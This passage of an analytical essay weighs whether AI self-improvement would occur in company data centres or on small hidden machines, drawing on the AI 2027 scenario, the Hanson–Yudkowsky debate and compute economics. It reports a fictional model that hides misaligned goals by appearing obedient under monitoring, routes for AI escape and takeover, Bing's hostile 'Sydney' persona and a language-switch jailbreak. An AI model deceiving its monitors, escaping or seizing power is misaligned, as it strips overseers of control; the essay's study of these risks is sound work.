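The last row explains the "millions of person-years" that Byrnes contrasted with his own estimate of 0 to 30. If 300,000 copies think 50 times as fast as people, they do 15 million person-years of thinking in a year, or nearly 4 million in three months. This labour speeds up progress only about fiftyfold, because the copies have to wait for experiments, which require compute.

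In the story, OpenBrain also needs data centres because its best AI in September 2027 is still about 4,000 times less efficient with compute than the human brain. That gap is wider than the thousandfold one Greenblatt imagined.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain how they arrived at such speeds. They assumed no growth in training compute, so what they forecast is a software intelligence explosion. For each stage they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help, and how many times faster the work would go with it. If the speedup rises exponentially from a to b over the course of a stage, Y years of human-only work take

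T = Y × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to their median guesses.

| Stage | Human-only time | Speedup at start and end | Time with AI doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best AI coder to the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 and 25 | About 5 months |
| From there to an AI vastly better than any human at AI research | 19 years | 25 and 250 | About 3½ months |
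| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 | About 2 months |

In this simplified version, 118 years of research take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran simulations over the full range of their guesses, including a 15 per cent chance that the first stage takes no time, and got a median of about a year. They thought the last stage might take human researchers anything from 2.4 years to a million years. The result also depends heavily on the speedups. If each were a fifth as large, the ten months would become more than four years, which is a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

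### How the authors changed their dates

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved its dates back in 2025 and then partly forward again in 2026. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

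*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI was progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. It also uses a new method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo guessed that the speedup was twofold, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in roughly spring 2028. The twofold starting point is uncertain, since the estimates he drew on ranged from almost no speedup to a fourfold one.

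In the same update, the group forecast a somewhat slower takeoff and judged very fast takeoffs less likely. Its earlier model had assumed that a better algorithm takes effect immediately, but a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before it gets any benefit. The updated model includes that training time. It still assumes that the research happens at the leading AI companies.

### Why the clusters would be online

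AI companies have good reasons to keep their clusters connected to the internet, even though a sealed cluster would have the same chips and could run the same experiments. One reason is that customers reach the models through the internet, and a company that shut them out would lose income that helps pay for its chips. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year for several years. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models for internal use but sells cheaper ones to the public.

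AI developers also want code and data from outside. OpenBrain trains its models to browse the web, and later gives teams of AI agents a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem to solve together. The company's human researchers work in a San Francisco office and have to connect to the machines from there.

Large companies may also spread the work on one model over several sites. In the scenario, three huge data centres run copies of a model to produce training data, while two others use the data to update it. The model is a file of about 2.5 terabytes that changes every day. At 100 gigabytes a second, the authors' figure for one data centre's outgoing capacity, sending it would take 25 seconds.

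An internet connection still isn't strictly necessary. Private lines could link the five data centres without touching the public internet, and a company could serve its customers from separate machines. Staff could move next to the cluster and bring in copies of outside data. All of that would take money and time, so a company in a race would probably do it only under pressure.

In *AI 2027*, the threat of spies and hackers leads AI projects to limit their outside connections. China puts much of its AI hardware at one air-gapped site beside a nuclear power station, with housing for the researchers, and American cyberattacks do it little immediate damage. The United States government later orders OpenBrain to restrict its own internet connections further. A company could thus disconnect a cluster partway through a takeoff and keep the same number of chips, with the same AI systems in charge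 of the research. The scenario's authors noted in 2026 that China did not seem to have merged its AI projects as they had predicted.

### Optimists and pessimists about control

People who expect self-improvement in company data centres disagree about whether the company would stay in control. A slow takeoff would help OpenAI keep its planned automated researcher under human supervision because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, people could test AI systems slightly below human level and governments would have time to get involved. But many companies and countries would be competing, with nobody in overall charge. In a fast takeoff, one company might have complete control of the process, but it would have to get everything right with little warning.

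*AI 2027* describes a pessimistic version of self-improvement inside an AI company. People need several days to check what one of the fictional company OpenBrain's models does in a day, so the company uses an older model to help monitor it. The next model's goals differ from those of its makers, and it is aware of this and good at appearing obedient. By then, OpenBrain's staff hear about the research after it has happened, much as a board of directors would.

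In this story, the White House knows by August 2027 that AI systems dominate OpenBrain's research, and some officials worry that one might go rogue. They let the work continue anyway because they expect to lose to China if it stops.

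## The case that progress will be spread across many organisations

Hanson doubts that any project could keep a lead like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* for long. He agrees that AI systems will improve AI systems, but he expects a great many companies, laboratories and customers to contribute. On this view, any one basement or data centre would host only a small part of the process.

### A company that improves its own tools

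Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate opens with an imaginary company Hanson called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements for its own staff, who use them to make the tools better still, until its costs are so low that it could take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

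He thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to build better computer tools, then led a skilled team that worked on it for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and an early version of linked documents. Yet the tools never made the team hugely productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

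Hanson doubted that travelling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought much the same about minds. At the 2011 debate he imagined giving a group of humans better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had accumulated so much knowledge.

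Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's work did not feed back strongly enough into the team's own abilities. A better mouse, for example, does not make its designer cleverer. A newer reason to doubt the comparison is that a company that can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, as OpenBrain does, might find the thousands of small insights without an outside community.

### Why leads usually shrink

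Hanson listed factors that determine how far the leading firm gets ahead of its competitors in industries such as lawnmowers and mobile phones. The gap is wider when the firms have very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when firms need supplies from each other, when information leaks, and when shared standards make the leaks easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others, including how quickly a project's output improves the project itself. They disagreed about which factors would matter most for AI.

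Leaks alone don't guarantee a close race. Suppose that rivals copy everything the leader does after L months, and that AI's ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every d months. The leader is then always ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If copying takes six months and ability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If ability doubles every month and copying still takes six months, the leader is 64 times as capable. Hanson's view therefore requires copying to speed up along with research. Copying might speed up, because the rivals would have AI too, but the leader could slow it by no longer publishing and by keeping its best models to itself.

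Hanson expects an explosion that involves the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to his 2023 summary of his views, quotes him as saying that world output now doubles about every fifteen years. He expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. It would last roughly a decade, after which output may double every few months or faster. In a local takeoff, by contrast, one project would have to grow from almost nothing to more than the rest of the world combined, while preventing everyone else from using its key innovation. In 2008 Hanson put the difference between one person and the world at a factor of about ten billion, which is about 33 doublings even if the rest of the world doesn't grow.

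Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, put the probability of a catastrophic local takeoff at much less than 1 per cent. He wrote that it would require, among other things, an advance that was a very large jump, improved abilities broadly and stayed secret within one project for a long time. He considered each condition rare and the combination rarer still. But critics object that these conditions would tend to occur together. A big enough jump in AI's research ability might well improve its other skills too, and would shorten the time the project needed to keep its secret. If each condition had a 1 in 20 chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. If a very large jump gave each of the other two a 1 in 2 chance, it would be 1 in 80.

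Hanson has better evidence that very large jumps are rare. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he referred to research which found that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones. He also pointed out that citations to academic papers show no sign, in any field, of progress coming in large chunks. But how often a paper is cited can be very different from how much it improves a machine. In the same interview, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate looks far too slow now, but his argument about leads doesn't depend on it.

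### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's main precedent was again the origin of humans, who took over much of the planet while chimpanzees got no share of the gains. Hanson agreed that some early innovations had extremely unequal results, and added a more extreme example, the form of life we belong to, which seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. But he argued that farming and industry had much less unequal results, mainly because information had become easier to copy. Hunters could learn to plant seeds, for example, whereas chimpanzees had no way to copy the human brain.

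The human precedent shows that a small group can outgrow everything around it when the others cannot copy its advantage. It is less useful for predicting a race between AI companies, because they can hire each other's staff and read the same research. Hanson's own trend is also weak evidence, since it rests on only three earlier transitions (to humans, farming and industry), too few to make a ten-year estimate for the next one at all reliable.

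Yudkowsky also expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that one could rarely use what another had learned. He argued that an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so growth would compound within the first AI instead of spreading. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might also keep other AIs off them. Hanson replied that new technologies often start in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a few that work.

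Yudkowsky's point about computers is still good, because two projects can use the same idea at once but not the same chip. But his point about designs depended on the projects staying different.

### How the predictions turned out

| Question in the debate | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AI projects be able to use each other's improvements? | Yes, as designs converged | Probably not, at least before takeoff | Most leading models share one basic design, the transformer |
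| Would progress need far more compute? | Yes, more than it needed new designs | Better algorithms would matter much more | Companies used vastly more compute, along with better algorithms |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Yes, a great deal | A good design could do without much of it | Language models learned from human writing, but some game programs did without it |
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising approach? | Yes | No | Language models overtook it |
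| Would computer copies of human brains arrive before other AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Other AI is far ahead |

Hanson did better on the first two questions, which are the most relevant to location. Among people who have since reviewed the debate, some give Hanson a small advantage overall, while others think Yudkowsky's arguments need only a few repairs.

One objection is that although a better training method works for many models, it is much harder to transfer what one model has learned directly into another. For example, averaging the weights of two language models generally works only if both started from the same partly trained model. Developers can share what a model has learned indirectly, by training another model on its answers.

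The result on compute is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human. His defenders say that researchers in 2008 might have got a long way with their hardware if they had known today's methods. That is possible, but it would not have helped anyone who had to discover those methods by running large experiments.

The evidence on how much human knowledge matters is mixed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites AlphaGo Zero, which started out knowing nothing about Go and became far better than people in three days. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II learned from human games before it played against itself. Language models depend even more on human writing. This supports Hanson's belief that knowledge matters, but it weakens his argument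 against an isolated machine, because anyone who can copy a trained model onto that machine can give it a large part of what people have written down.

Leads in AI have also been fairly small so far. In 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #162*, listed "persistent model parity" as something that needed explaining. *FP! Week In Review #41* reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, had topped a popular coding benchmark. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that others can download its trained parameters. These cases fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, but a close race between a handful of companies is far from progress spread across the whole economy. It is also little evidence of what would happen once AI could do the research without people, which was the main subject of the debate.

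### What a data centre could learn without customers

Hanson's people in the forest would lack knowledge that others already had. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a related argument about information that nobody has collected yet. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI may soon automate AI research, but he argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would then keep raising their scores on their own tests without becoming much better at most work outside.

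Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, but for most jobs AI companies have only writing about the job, not step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because code is the work itself and the internet is full of it. No such archive exists for negotiating or raising money for a start-up, so even AI that learned a hundred times more from each example would have no examples to learn from.

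Reed doesn't think simulations would solve this. An AI could practise running for president in a simulated election, but without real voters it couldn't tell whether it was improving. Some of the information doesn't exist beforehand, because people reveal what they want by how they respond to what they are offered. He concludes that AI companies would have to put their models to work throughout the economy, or spend a lot of time and money recreating parts of it.

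A data centre with a fast internet connection would still be isolated in Reed's sense if its AI systems worked only on AI research. An air-gapped cluster might not be, because it could learn from real use if staff kept bringing in the results, though more slowly.

If Reed is right, AI should improve fastest where a computer can check the answers. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won. A computer can also check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so an AI can practise mathematics for as long as it has chips to run on. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits this account, but it also shows how much a data centre could achieve without customers.

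Some parts of programming are hard to check. Reed cites evidence from SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Speed is easier to judge. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for improving kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. Developers can time a kernel on the chip without asking a customer. Clark expects the benchmark to help China "do its own form of RSI", or recursive self-improvement. Researchers can measure progress in much of AI research in similar ways, for example by testing whether a change in training makes a model's predictions more accurate.

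Self-improvement in a data centre could therefore make an AI much better at AI research, mathematics and parts of programming. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests judging a takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress occur each year in physical technologies such as batteries and robotics. By that measure, the takeoff might still be slow, but the AI could be dangerous. It could practise hacking without ever having a customer, because an attempt to break into a test computer either works or fails.

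An AI could also leave the data centre knowing little about most jobs but able to learn them very quickly. Reed answers that the AI researchers inside the data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. Byrnes's example of the cortex counts against this, since its way of learning evolved on the savannah and later worked for building rockets. Life on the savannah was varied, but so are the thousands of games, programs and simulated worlds a company could give its AI, and nobody knows how much variety would be enough.

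Reed's argument is a bigger problem for secret projects than for the large AI companies, which already have customers. If data from real use limits progress, the company with the most customers might even increase its lead. Reed thinks organisations that hold such data have far more power than they realise and should use it, as Ukraine is doing. He also thinks AI companies might respond by taking over one industry after another. Progress would then depend on activity across the economy, but a single company would control much of that activity.

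### Warning without a single switch

If progress is spread across many organisations, people should have more time to see what is coming. Hanson thinks that during a decade-long transition, ordinary testing could reveal AI systems whose goals differed from their owners'. A comment under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objected that AI companies had no automatic way to stop a training run when a model became dangerous, and no good measure of danger to trigger a stop.

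Even a local takeoff might give some warning. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that if the takeoff took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy would be much harder if many companies were selling similar AI systems, but there would also be no single machine to destroy.

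In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) recommends learning from concrete examples, because control usually depends on details. He writes that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars. Waiting for concrete examples makes sense if the first dangerous systems are weak enough for people to learn from their mistakes, but in a fast local takeoff, there might be no chance to apply lessons from the first one.

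Progress is also harder to stop when it is spread across many organisations. If twenty organisations contributed equally, closing one would remove only a twentieth of the work, and the others could still use whatever the closed one had shared. A government could order a company to shut down its servers, but it could not recall every downloaded copy of a model. A general halt would need agreement among many companies and countries, some of which would gain by continuing.

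Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth and that the new rulers are unlikely to be much like us. People could gradually lose control to many AI systems in many organisations, without any one project ever getting far ahead.

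## Why location matters in the takeoff debate

People who expect AI self-improvement to happen on a small machine usually also expect it to be fast, to come without warning, to finish before anyone can intervene and to leave one project in charge, while those who expect it in company data centres tend to expect the opposite. None of these beliefs follows from location alone, and some of the best-known writers in the debate combine them differently.

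### Speed

Byrnes expects a takeoff to need far less hardware than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. But he notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that they agree with him, for very different reasons, that the world would change radically in months rather than years. Christiano also expected AI to take over AI research at large labs, but he thought the takeoff would probably be slow.

Speed depends more directly on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it helps with the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. Training a leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

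Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that better software alone has about a 50 per cent chance of making progress accelerate, if regulation and other human obstacles don't get in the way. Adding chip design raises the chance to about 75 per cent, and adding chip production raises it to about 90 per cent. These estimates are very rough. If software isn't enough, any takeoff, even one that starts in the world's largest data centre, will have to wait for new chips or possibly new factories.

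There is one good reason to associate small machines with speed. A desktop computer can't manufacture chips, so a takeoff that happened entirely on one would have to come from better software, and software improvements have the shortest delays. But a large cluster can improve its software too, and it can test more ideas at once.

The word "slow" adds to the confusion, because Christiano used it for a smooth takeoff, without sudden jumps. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff might finish at an earlier date. Suppose that in one world AI becomes useful for research in 2028, speeds up the work, and leads to superintelligence in 2033. In another, AI is little help until 2038, when somebody finds a missing idea and has a superintelligence within a month. The second takeoff is much faster, but people in the first world have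 five fewer years to prepare.

### One leader or many

Cheap hardware could lead to many competitors or to a single winner. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of potential competitors, but he also expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush or take over all the others if it chooses to.

Byrnes's argument uses the idea of "free energy", which he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano. It means unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly defended chips, profitable trades and people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano suggested that AI systems with good goals could use up these opportunities first and leave little for a dangerous system. Byrnes replies that what counts as an opportunity depends on the AI's ability. He argues that even if mediocre AI systems ran on computers all over the world for five years, a superintelligence would still find plenty that they had missed.

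This argument depends on large jumps in ability, whatever the size of the machine. Byrnes thinks dividing the climb to superintelligence into five steps wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be big enough to overwhelm everything before it. If the steps were smaller than he expects, or several groups took them within days of each other, perhaps no single AI would get far enough ahead.

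Knowing that a takeoff would begin in a data centre isn't enough to predict the number of leaders either, because three different kinds of takeoff could begin in the same one. Forethought expects a takeoff driven by software alone to favour whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and thinks power could end up with one company. If the takeoff also needed better chips, the leader would depend on chip companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needed many more factories, China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part.

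### Warning

A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can know where it is and still not know what its AI systems can do. For example, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. A small machine might be hidden from everyone, including the people who would want to stop it.

Even the machine's owners might not recognise the danger. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn continuously, so it could later work out things that it didn't understand when it was tested. He also says that many of the researchers working towards it describe their work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", and he worries that campaigners against language models will mistake them for allies.

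An internet connection gives outsiders more to observe, since customers can try the models and security researchers can look for odd behaviour online. It also gives an AI a way to escape. Disconnecting a cluster would make escape harder but could leave outsiders with less warning.

A warning is useful only if people have time to react. In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that he expected a noticeable build-up before AI reached the human level. He was unsure whether it would last more than a couple of years, and thought it might well be too short for governments to respond. The world took decades to start taking global warming seriously, and the coronavirus took months or years to change people's thinking. If a government needs a year to act, six months' notice from a famous data centre won't be enough. Even with enough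 time, a government could decide to go ahead, as the White House does in *AI 2027*.

### Whether people can step in

Location matters most directly here, because nobody can shut down a machine they haven't found. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people manage to stop or redirect a dangerous takeoff 40 per cent of the time if it happens in a known data centre, and 5 per cent of the time if it happens on a hidden small machine. If p is the probability that it happens in the data centre, the overall chance of success is

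0.40 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that self-improvement would happen in a data centre gets an estimate of 36.5 per cent, while someone who is 10 per cent sure gets 8.5 per cent. They could agree about everything else and still be 28 percentage points apart. The table shows how these estimates change with the success rates.

| Success in a data centre | Success on a hidden machine | Overall, if 90% sure of the data centre | Overall, if 10% sure |
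|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 36.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 45.5% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 15% | 37.5% | 17.5% |

A success rate of only 10 per cent in the data centre might mean that the takeoff was too fast for knowing its location to help much. The two people's estimates would then differ by only 4 percentage points. If the success rates were the same in both locations, location would no longer affect the overall chance of success.

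Location could still affect what each person should work on. Raising the success rate in data centres from 40 to 50 per cent adds nine points to the first person's overall chance of success and only one point to the second's. Raising the success rate on hidden machines from 5 to 15 per cent adds one point to the first person's chance and nine to the second's.

The example assumes that the takeoff will happen in one place or the other. If people stopped it in a data centre and someone later repeated it on a small machine, people would have to stop it again. With the original success rates, the chance of succeeding both times would be 2 per cent if the two attempts to stop it were independent.

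Secrecy could also help a cautious group. Byrnes thinks that a group could slow its own takeoff only if it was far ahead and kept its algorithms very secret. It could then use its lead for safety tests, although he expects this to gain months at best. Hiding the machine would keep out people who wanted to shut it down, but also people who wanted to copy it and race ahead.

### Ngo's four factors

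*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) describes two ways people could lose control to AI systems with harmful goals. A single system might make technological breakthroughs and use them to seize power. Or several systems might gain influence until they were more powerful than people and any AI systems still on people's side. Ngo lists four factors that affect whether either happens: the speed of AI development, the transparency of the systems, limits on how people deploy them, and political and economic coordination.

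Of these, transparency probably depends least on location, because how well people can understand what a system is doing comes mostly from its design. A model that reasons in English is easier to follow than one that reasons in long lists of numbers, whichever computer it runs on. Location mainly affects who can inspect the system. Location doesn't determine speed either, though the amount of hardware can affect it.

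Limits on deployment depend heavily on whether the AI is online and who is in charge. An AI on a desktop computer with no internet connection can reach far less than one that serves millions of customers. But Byrnes's small machine is online, and an air gap offers less protection if AI systems decide what the staff carry in and out.

Coordination depends most on how much hardware self-improvement needs. If only a few companies could afford enough chips, their governments might agree on rules and check that everyone followed them. That would be far harder if tens of thousands of groups could afford enough. Someone who discovered that a gaming card was enough should therefore become much more pessimistic about coordination, but would have little reason to change their mind about transparency.

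### Does the danger depend on a fast local takeoff?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. A central problem is alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that people would have only one real chance to get it right.

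In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that this conclusion requires a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. She thinks people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a "village idiot" and Einstein, but it has spent quite a while there. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff.

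The novelist and AI safety researcher Max Harms defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks a fast takeoff is at least somewhat likely, but he also thinks slow progress would probably end in catastrophe. He argues that an AI's makers could fail to control its goals whether they took a month or ten years to build it, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power. The AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way to show that their argument doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement.

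Harms also doesn't think the danger requires one dominant AI. He sees no reason why several couldn't take off at about the same time, and the book suggests that thousands of superhuman AI systems might wait for a good moment to act. Continuous progress can also be fast. *AI 2027* extends existing trends and still reaches an intelligence explosion.

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect too late to try deflecting twice. Their experience with spacecraft would be useful, but they would have only one chance, because failure would be global and permanent. He agrees that people could learn from weaker AI systems. But a weak AI might refrain from trying to seize power simply because it would fail, so the first AI able to succeed might also be the first to try seriously.

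A commenter on Harms's essay rejected the idea that there would be one decisive AI. The commenter imagined genetically engineered people who became a little more capable with each generation and gradually took over the top jobs, without anyone ever building "the superhuman". AI systems might likewise gain control bit by bit, and developers could correct each version's faults in the next.

Developers have already fixed some faults in deployed chatbots. In 2023, "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and reacted with jealous rage when it failed. Collier wrote that by 2025 such open hostility was extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. But she agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the methods that fixed it might not work on much more capable systems.

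In the comments under Harms's essay, Collier accepted that she had overstated how extreme a takeoff the book requires. She still thought the book's argument needed a sharp break between earlier systems and the first dangerous one. In her view, gradual progress means people *might* be fine, which is enough to refute the claim that they will certainly die. She would accept that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

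Collier also questioned whether every superintelligence could take over the world. An AI might be better than any human expert and still need slow biological experiments, for example, or face effective resistance from people and other AI systems. Its attempt could then fail without destroying everyone, and people could learn from a case much closer to a successful takeover than anything today's models provide.

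Another commenter replied that safeguards often fail in ways their makers didn't expect. Companies had trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier answered that safeguards have also often worked. The examples are good reason to expect more failures, but they don't show that every safeguard must fail.

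Harms is right that danger doesn't require a fast local takeoff, since people could also lose control gradually to many systems, as in Ngo's other scenario. But Collier has the better argument about certainty. How many chances people get to correct mistakes depends on how quickly they can make each correction compared with how fast AI is advancing. Suppose it takes six months to notice a serious failure, understand it and train a better model. If AI systems are dangerous but unable to take over for three years, there is time for about six corrections, but if that stage lasts three months, there isn't time for one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that in a fast explosion, the world by default won't have time for slow trial and error.

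Spreading progress across many organisations doesn't automatically make it safer either. If twenty organisations each had a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 64 per cent. That risk would be less worrying if the other organisations' AI systems could contain a failure. But Ngo told Filan that he didn't expect a large collection of AI systems to be much safer than a single one. Many would probably be copies, so if the original had the wrong goals, the copies would too.

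People also have to act before changing course becomes too hard. A commenter on Harms's essay argued that the point of no return might come long before AI visibly took over, because stopping AI gets more expensive as more of the stock market depends on it.

Byrnes's scenario would leave the fewest chances. He argues that researchers need to work out how to align and safely test the new kind of AI while it still looks irrelevant. He doesn't think they can leave this work to the new AI, because by the time it could help, inventing a superintelligence would be much easier for it than aligning one.

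## How much computing power self-improvement needs

The team in Greenblatt's basement scenario has less hardware than 32 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 1.25 to 2.19 million. A small team could make up that difference only if AI research needed very few chips, or if cleverer researchers could do without most of them.

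### What AI companies use their chips for

The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that this money also pays for experiments at various sizes, training data generated by AI systems, and models that are never released. It estimates that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The final runs' share of the calculations performed was probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, for example while somebody fixes a failed job.

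Companies run so many experiments because it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will work, and a small test can give the wrong answer. Suppose, for example, that a model's error score is C^−0.10 with the current method and 1.2 × C^−0.12 with a new one, where C is the compute used, counted in units of the smallest test. In the smallest test, the new method looks 20 per cent worse. It catches up only when C reaches about 9,100, and when C is a million its error score is 9 per cent lower. A team with only enough compute for the smallest test would reject the new method, but one that could run tests of several sizes might notice that the new method's score was falling faster.

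Some evidence suggests that real improvements work better at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Better algorithms made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. At those rates, the thousandfold gain that Greenblatt imagined would take about 17 years on small models and seven and a half on large ones. But small models haven't always improved so slowly. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700, which is also about 2.5-fold a year.

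Research takes up a large part of the companies' compute, even counting the chips that serve customers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two uses in 2025.

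OpenAI's research share was higher in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year and just under $2 billion on compute for serving customers. By these estimates, about two-thirds of the total went to research and development other than final training runs. The figures include a forecast for the end of the year because they come from documents that investors received in September 2024.

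A developer can use less compute for a final training run while spending more on research. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure but found almost no public data on how large that share is at any company.

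Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. Some of that compute will serve customers, but it would be strange to commit to so much if managers expected a few dozen chips to be enough for self-improvement. The spending is evidence of what managers believe, and they might be wrong.

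### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and its AI researchers keep getting more numerous and more productive. Economists describe this kind of situation with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

research output = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of AI labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight compute has. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote it in another form, the elasticity of substitution:

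σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, a company that wants the same output at the lowest cost will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

Take a = 0.5 and start with K = L = 1, so that output is 1. Now hold K fixed and let L grow. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output is

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L)

As L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited labour can at most double output. If σ = 0.8, then ρ = −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5^−4, or 16. Output has no ceiling when σ = 1, where the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5, or when σ is above 1.

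| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
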